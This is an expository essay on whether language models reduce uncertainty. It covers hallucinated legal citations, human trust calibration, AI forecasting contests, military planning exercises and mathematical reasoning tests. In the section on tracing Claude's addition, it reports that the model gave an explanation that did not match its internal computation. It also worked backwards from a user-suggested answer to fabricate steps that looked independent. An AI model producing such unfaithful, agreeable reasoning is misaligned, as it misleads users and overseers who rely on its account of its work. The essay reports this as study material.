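A citation such as 925 F.3d 1339, which ChatGPT gave for *Varghese*, consists of a volume, a series and a page. The numbers are largely arbitrary, and models remember them badly. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and Yin (2026) asked 21 models to supply citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but misleading answer more than 94% of the time. So if better technology explains the decline in Charlotin's count, tools that look cases up are probably a large part of the reason.

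The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches a database for relevant documents, then gives them to the model along with the question. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can read the year in a retrieved record instead of recalling it. Legal publishers advertised this as a cure, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

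In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. The three commercial tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use today because the publishers have had two years to improve the products and the questions were designed partly to expose weaknesses.

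The reasons for the errors have probably changed less than the error rates. A search program mostly finds documents whose text resembles the question, but whether a decision applies also depends on the court, the date and how later courts treated it. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied a test from the abortion case *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case that was the law for decades, so much of the text about abortion law still treats it as valid. A model may follow its training text even when the retrieved document contradicts it.

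### Real cases cited for things they do not say

The brief in *Mata* already had this problem with the real decisions it cited. Castel found that only one of them fully supported the point the lawyers had used it for, and another supported its point in part. This misuse drew less attention than the invented cases, but a database search can't catch it.

In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, such an error survived a correction. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the defendants complained in January about fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the other side's brief. The opposing lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

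Language models can help to check such claims, with mixed results. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Fourteen versions of leading models then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page if it was about the right topic.

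The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In the court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but also rejected 35% of the correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 37% of the wrong pages but rejected just 4% of the correct citations. If one citation in ten points to the wrong page, approval by Claude Opus 4.6 lowers the chance that a citation is wrong only from 10% to about 7%. Some of the supposed errors may have been debatable, since three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. This disagreement can't account for most of the misses.

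In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had models judge 3,396 short claims about recent New York decisions, and the best model reached 97% accuracy. The models were worse at noticing that a decision didn't address a claim than that it contradicted one. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had GPT-5 look for errors they had planted in excerpts from briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but GPT-5's overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

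These failures are stronger evidence against understanding than an invented page number is. In Verma's test, the model had the cited page and only had to recognise that the page didn't support the claim. Mistaking a page on the right topic for one that supports the claim is a failure of reading, and better retrieval won't fix it.

### How sure readers are, and how sure the model is

Lawyers have a duty to check a chatbot's answers, but most people who ask one a question have only the answer itself to go by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 participants in the United States could judge such answers.

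Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to the participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they grouped the answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If readers give 90% confidence to a group of answers and 60% are right, that group's gap is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

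| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: the model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

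Readers given ordinary explanations were overconfident about the multiple-choice answers and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

The choice of questions may explain part of the readers' overconfidence. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the model's confidence, so they included unusually many that it found hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who knew roughly how accurate the model usually is would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't so easily explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends on ranking the answers, not on estimating the model's overall accuracy.

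In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the model's explanations. The model said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement of about nine words. Readers adjusted their confidence to the wording. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference too small to mean much.

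Steyvers and colleagues tested what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where it already did. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of explanations that said "I am not sure" when the model's probability was 65% or less and "I am sure" when it was above 75%. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows. The researchers chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. With GPT-3.5, though, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations.

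The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer either. Outside an experiment they could have looked it up, and prompting people to do so is probably the main benefit of an honest "I am not sure".

A developer can't get this benefit just by asking a model to sound unsure. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When it was told to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it invented a doubt, just as *Varghese* had been invented. It wrote that the carts' velocities might differ and ended by choosing another option.

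Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound so sure. Human raters prefer detailed explanations, so training on their ratings may produce overly convincing ones. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. They didn't test either idea. All three models are now old, and current ones may express doubt differently.

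### The cost of trusting too much

The logarithmic penalty for misplaced trust can be worked out for any source and any reader. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, a source is right with probability a, and the reader trusts its answers with probability t. The reader's expected loss in bits is

L = −(a log₂ t + (1 − a) log₂(1 − t)).

If the source is right 70% of the time and the reader trusts it at 70%, the average loss is 0.88 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for a reader who ignores the source. A reader who trusts the same source at 95% loses an average of 0.7 × 0.074 + 0.3 × 4.322, or about 1.35 bits, which is more than they would lose by ignoring it.

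| Reader's trust | Loss if the source is right 70% of the time | Loss if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 2.00 | 0.68 |

Trusting a source slightly too much does little harm. A reader with the 70% source does better than someone without it as long as they trust it at less than about 86%. A reader who trusts at 95% gains from any source that is right more than about 78% of the time, so a more accurate model can make that level of trust harmless. Trusting too little also does harm, since someone who treats a 90% source as a 70% one loses 0.64 bits instead of 0.47.

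This penalty applies to beliefs, and whether it matters in practice depends on the choices a person has. Someone who must answer yes or no immediately should follow a source that is right 70% of the time, so overtrusting it doesn't change their answer. Overtrust does harm when they could have checked. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 and a check that always finds it costs $100. A reader who thinks the source is right 95% of the time expects to lose $50 by not checking, so they don't check. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is actually $300, and they should have paid for the check. Schwartz made this kind of mistake, and checking would have taken him almost no effort.

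Questions about voting can be similar, since a wrong deadline may keep someone from voting and the election office publishes the right one. Suppose a chatbot gets one in four of these questions wrong, and each is a yes-or-no question with even odds. A voter who trusted every answer at 95% would lose an average of 1.14 bits per question, slightly more than the 1 bit lost by a voter with no chatbot. The exact figure would differ in practice, because real voting questions vary more and many voters already have some idea of the answer.

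### Where people do better with a model

The people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments overestimated the models but probably still benefited from using them. They got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM 2's. In an earlier study, similar people without a model got 35% right on similar questions. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but the later experiment deliberately included many that were hard for the models, so if anything the comparison understates the benefit.

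Participants improved almost entirely by copying the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who know little about a subject can therefore make fewer errors with a model while remaining far too sure of its answers, because misplaced confidence doesn't lower an accuracy score. Telling them to be sceptical won't help much unless they also have some way to find the right answer.

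There is less evidence about experts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes a study in which law professors compared AI tools' answers about contract law with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. The professors knew the subject, so their preference deserves more weight than that of a shopper who can't see a product's features. But the review points out that the study wasn't designed to measure reliability, and an expert can prefer a clear and thorough answer without looking up the cases it cites.

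## Forecasting contests and military planning: whether models reduce uncertainty about events

Forecasting directly tests whether a language model reduces uncertainty. Nobody can look up next month's petrol price, and the model can't have memorised it, because it didn't exist when developers collected the training text. Once the month has passed, anyone can compare the outcome with the probability the model gave.

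In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing human experts this way in the 1980s. Respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, so he collected predictions that would turn out clearly right or wrong, and waited. The specialists did barely better than chance. He later described a small group of people who forecast well, and called them superforecasters. Harford sees the same reason to test language models, because they too are good at plausible self-justification, and a forecast can be right or wrong however good the justification sounds.

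### Scoring a probability

One forecast proves little. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, that is what should occur one time in five. Contests therefore average a score over many questions. The best-known is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the event happens 80% of the time, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

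Exaggerating doesn't help. If an event has a chance c and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

c(1 − c) + (p − c)².

The first part comes from the event's uncertainty, and the second is a penalty for misstating the probability. When the chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 95% has an expected score of 0.1825, instead of the 0.16 expected for saying 80%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities get the best expected score. Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score. Of the two calibrated rain forecasters described earlier, the one who always says 50% gets 0.25 and the one who says 90% or 10% gets 0.09.

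Judging a score also requires knowing how well someone could do without looking at the individual questions. In a contest that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No. A program that gave a 33% chance of Yes every time would have scored about 0.22, so a score of 0.21 would have been only slightly better.

### Bots against professional forecasters

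In September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot called laertes leading on 20 August, with people in second and third place and AI systems in five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

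The winner of a large open contest has usually been lucky as well as good, and the strongest human forecasters may not have entered. Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus also chose ten professional forecasters ("Pros") for their records and had them answer a random sample of 99 of the questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't earn a bot a place. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

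If the bots gave probability b to what actually happened and the Pros gave it h, the bots' score on that question was

100 × ln(b/h).

A negative score means the Pros did better. The score applies the logarithmic penalty used earlier for misplaced trust to the difference between two forecasters. The last column of the table illustrates each season's average with the probability the bots would have given to an outcome the Pros thought 80% likely.

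| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability when the Pros gave 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 79.8% |

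*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question. Their lead a year earlier was about 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead corresponds to 0.29 bit per question, and a 0.26-point lead to less than 0.004 bit. The summer lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. The interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, includes true leads of up to about six points for either team.

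The best individual human forecasters still beat the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The spring results suggest that the two teams made different kinds of errors. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the rest, though there were too few questions of each type to draw a firm conclusion.

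The contest doesn't penalize bots for some of the worst mistakes they could make, because Metaculus' software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted range. People can't enter such forecasts either, so the comparison between bots and people is still fair, but someone who uses a bot outside the contest doesn't have this protection.

### What a forecasting system adds to a language model

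Metaculus' own bots are simple. Each one searches the news, gives a language model the question and the results, gets five forecasts and combines them. The prompt is about 30 lines long and includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

Combining forecasts helps because errors in different directions partly cancel. If an event has a 70% chance and two forecasts give it 50% and 90%, each forecast has an expected penalty of 0.04 for misstating the chance, while their average has none. Errors that every forecast shares don't cancel, and semantic entropy has the same weakness. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included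 weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Longer reasoning helped too. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and in every pair the bot that reasoned more did better. The evidence that search helps is surprisingly weak. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. The one with Metaculus' usual news service did better than the one with no search, but their margins of error overlapped. Perhaps the background supplied with each question was often enough.

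The more elaborate systems have pulled ahead of these simple ones. A simple bot came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best simple bot came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. According to its maker, that spring's winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel, examines the web pages that will settle the question, and combines repeated forecasts from language models. Metaculus doesn't claim that these methods explain the win. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots, so building a strong one doesn't require a large organisation.

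### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Questions differ in difficulty, so a forecaster's score means little without someone else's score on the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. This is a problem for ForecastBench, the other main comparison of people and machines. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench and published its conclusion the same month in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

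Harford reports ForecastBench index scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. Perfect foresight would score 100, and saying 50% every time would score 50. Harford explains 68.9 as the score of someone who gives 68.9% to some events, all of which happen, and 31.1% to others, none of which do. This example makes superforecasters sound rather weak because such a person would be badly underconfident. A calibrated forecaster who was 89% sure every time and right 89% of the time would have the same average Brier score, about 0.097. If the questions had even odds, these forecasts would remove about half of the uncertainty.

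However, the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but Harford notes that its organizers admit the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts.

The strongest objections concern prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from these markets and gives forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it. On those questions, someone who already has the price gains little from consulting a language model or a superforecaster, but a model is more useful where there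 is no market.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. In its one example, a forecast about the Federal Reserve, the superforecasters barely changed their estimate and turned out to be right. One example is weak evidence, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the worry is reasonable. The article also repeats the claim that Metaculus' Pros had led the models "by a large margin" in every contest. That was a fair summary of most contests up to mid-2025, but it doesn't fit either 2026 contest.

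### From forecasting to planning

A planner needs to know what will happen if we do one thing rather than another. Models may be worse at this than at predicting what will happen, which is what most contest questions test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the top superforecasters.

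Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. In Alexander's example, the economy may be more likely to do badly if the Democrats win an election, because a weak economy helps them win and then continues. That forecast doesn't show that electing them would harm the economy. Similarly, a general who notices that reinforced positions fall more often than others could mistakenly infer that reinforcements make things worse. Those positions may fall more often because commanders reinforce the ones under the heaviest attack.

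War makes the problem harder because no two crises are quite alike, opponents try to deceive, and hardly anyone goes back to score the estimates that went into a plan. Some military researchers nevertheless want to give language models much of a headquarters staff's work. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) oppose this in *AI Command and Staff*. They report that its supporters consider staff structures inherited from Napoleon's time out of date, and think commanders may come to carry out sound machine strategies even though nobody can follow the reasoning.

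It is easier to defend using models for the ordinary estimates in a plan, such as whether a port will stay open or how long a repair will take, because some of these closely resemble the questions in a forecasting contest. Alexander points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions. No study has yet measured how well this works, but unaided human judgment isn't very good either, if the specialists Tetlock studied are a guide.

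The case against is that a written plan can contain dozens of assumptions in the same assured tone without giving a probability for any of them, whereas a forecasting bot has to give a number, which Metaculus scores. If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 90% likely, the chance that they all hold is only 35%. The plan will still read smoothly, and readers tend to mistake fluent detail for knowledge, as participants did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

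### Two exercises at the US Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf support the case against with two exercises from July 2025, in which Army officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. In the first, officers on a staff course played a war game about the Pacific. The organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at first because of problems in earlier experiments. When they allowed it during an early phase of planning, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. When the team discovered the flaw thirty minutes into play, one member still replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

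In the second exercise, officers training as strategists wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator later said that student proposals had left out Taiwan ever since it stopped being a popular news topic. This class left it out too, and nothing in Donovan's answers had drawn their attention to it.

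Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no scores and no comparison with similar teams that worked without Donovan. People also get attached to their own flawed first plans, so the war game can't show whether Donovan made this worse. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which would probably detect a shortage of resources more often. But people may defer more to a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem they saw.

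Their explanation for the second exercise is less convincing. They think language models can extend patterns from past data but can't reason abductively, which they define as deciding in the face of the unknown. But the connection between China and Taiwan is well known, and GPT-4o's training text must have covered it at length. More likely, GPT-4o left it out because nothing in the scenario or the students' requests brought it up. The students missed it too. The facilitator noticed it from experience of similar cases, since earlier classes had written about Taiwan. The exercise does show that a staff can't count on a model's output to include what everyone has overlooked.

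Wilcox and Metcalf also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who looked at command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern. That is a good reason to doubt a machine trained on past wars, and it also casts doubt on the lessons officers draw from them. The officers' advantage may instead be what they know about their own troops, such as whether an exhausted battalion can manage another night march. Much of that knowledge isn't written down where a model could read it.

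### What decides whether a model lowers uncertainty

Questions about petrol prices are well suited to forecasting. The answer arrives within weeks, so bot makers can find out what went wrong and improve their systems. Feedback on a war plan is rare and harder to interpret. Military planners see how the chosen plan turned out but not how the rejected ones would have done. If a forecast of an attack leads to preparations that deter it, the forecast will look wrong even if the attack would otherwise have happened.

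Calibration also depends on repeated, similar cases, so an 80% forecast means much less where the past is a poor guide. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. A single surprise at 5% is not unusual, but underestimating progress every year suggests that the forecasts are biased.

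A system can reduce uncertainty about an event only if it can find relevant evidence. Factories, ships and elections leave public traces, but a decision to start a war may be known to only a handful of people, in which case no amount of searching or averaging forecasts will reveal it.

An adversary can also exploit people's trust in a system's past accuracy. Wilcox and Metcalf begin with a fictional scene in a NATO command post, where an AI system identifies a swarm of attack drones with 98.7% confidence and recommends firing. Someone is jamming the unit that could confirm this, and the officer in charge suspects a trap meant to make NATO shoot first. A colleague points out that the system was almost always right in training. Suppose that 987 of every 1,000 such alarms in training were genuine. If an enemy learns what sets off the alarm and uses decoys to trigger 500 more, only 987 of 1,500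 alarms will be genuine, or 66%, though the screen may still show 98.7%.

A single war contains questions of both kinds. Staffs could ask a system for probabilities on supplies, weather and repairs, then record and score them to learn how far to trust it on those subjects. That record wouldn't justify trusting it about the enemy's intentions. It would also help if staffs made their own estimates first, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend, so that the machine's answer doesn't anchor them. Harford adds that much of the value of scenario planning comes from experts and decision-makers thinking a problem through together, a benefit they lose if they only read the result.

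### Whether good forecasts count as understanding

On an ability-based account, understanding includes predicting new cases well. Forecasting contests are better evidence of this ability than most tests, because nobody can memorise the answers in advance. The bots' record in 2026 is therefore some evidence that they understand. But any understanding it shows belongs to the whole system of model, search and averaging, and not necessarily to the language model alone.

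But good forecasting and understanding can each occur without the other. Tetlock's specialists forecast badly, but those who had spent their careers on the Soviet Union presumably understood something about it. A forecaster can also score quite well by favouring the status quo or copying a market price. Someone who predicts rain from the number of people carrying umbrellas may do very well without understanding the weather. Their lack of understanding would become obvious only if they had to suggest how to prevent a flood.

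Questions about what would happen if someone intervened are therefore a better test of understanding, and AI systems have a weaker record on them. They are hard to score because we can't observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to measure the effect. Success would show that a system can predict the effects of actions in a world with fixed rules, but not that it can predict how a real government would respond to an attack.

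## Altered word problems and machine-checked proofs: understanding and certainty in mathematics

Anyone who knows the rules can check a mathematical answer immediately, whereas a forecaster has to wait for the outcome. Mathematics questions are also easy to change without changing the method needed to solve them. A pupil who can work out the price of three pens at $2 each can do the same for four notebooks at $5. A language model that can solve only the pen problem has learned something narrower than multiplication. In 2024 and 2025, tests that altered questions in this way provided some of the best-known evidence that language models do not understand mathematics.

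### Kiwis that were smaller than average

By 2024, leading models answered about 95% of the questions in GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. The questions and answers had been online since 2021, so the models might have memorised some of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 of the problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, but the strongest models' scores barely changed, with GPT-4o staying at about 95%.

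Adding an irrelevant fact lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, among others, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems altered in this way, accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points for GPT-4o, 17.5 for the early reasoning model o1-preview and 65 for the small model Phi-3-mini. Showing the models several worked examples beforehand made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training text rather than reasoning.

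A wrong answer doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. Millière and Buckner cite cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence, and point out that something unrelated to the ability being tested can spoil performance. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader might take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out. The study didn't test how many people would. But small kiwis still count toward the total, and the models probably subtracted them because they had learned to use every number in a problem, a habit that works on almost all school problems.

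The weakness has lessened but not disappeared. Hu and colleagues' car wash question contains the same kind of distracting detail, a distance of 50 metres, and it still misled many models in 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves, seven take 127 and ten take 1,023.

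The study focused on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their success rate fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The length of the solutions can't fully explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle.

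Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs of travellers across under the rules, but the scoring still marked models as failing them. The largest towers required more moves than a model could print within its output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote correct programs.

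These objections undermine only the most extreme results. If a move takes about ten tokens, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc tower, but the models were already failing with ten discs. They also failed on smaller river crossings that can be solved.

Occasional slips could explain part of the collapse with the discs. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 127 moves without an error 88% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy per move, its chance of completing 1,023 moves is about one in 30,000. Its success rate would collapse suddenly as discs were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

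In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy, had it work out one move at a time and took votes on each move. The success depended on the whole setup rather than the model alone, but it confirms that controlling small errors was a large part of the difficulty. By the end of 2026, models were producing formal proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long, which a checking program would have rejected for a single invalid step.

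### How Claude added 36 and 59

Altered problems test a model by its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) instead traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it adds two numbers.

Pupils learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Claude instead used two processes at the same time. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which has to be 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the two results together give the answer.

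The last-digit process was also active without a written sum, when the model predicted the year of a journal article, which depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. The network had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums. Its method was an unusual but effective mix of calculation and look-up, with a kind of table for single digits.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the textbook method, including carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the network hadn't used it. Claude had learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and had learned to explain addition by predicting explanations that people had written, and nothing in that training makes the explanation match the process.

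In another, more troubling example, the researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, which it had no means of working out, and mentioned that they had got 4 themselves. Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get this figure. To a reader, the steps would have looked like an independent calculation that confirmed the suggested answer.

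A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Steps written before the answer can help produce it, because the network takes them as input as it continues, but the cosine example shows that they can also be made to fit an answer supplied in advance. The account may still be valuable as an argument. Anyone can confirm that 6 and 9 make 15 and that carrying the 1 gives 95, whatever happened inside the network. Mathematicians likewise require a proof to be valid but don't require it to describe how its author found it.

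### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebra, was false. He had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. The Monash Lens article *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It held that if inputs close to one another always give different outputs, then inputs far apart must give different outputs too. This ruled out polynomial maps that behave like a spiral staircase, where neighbouring steps stand above different points of the floor but steps one full turn apart stand above the same point.

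Claude's example does. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A longer but routine calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, every point has a region around it in which different inputs give different outputs.

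In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why such a short check settles the matter and why the example still looks like a miracle. With formulas of this size, the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to vanish. A polynomial of the same size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could find such an example by brute force.

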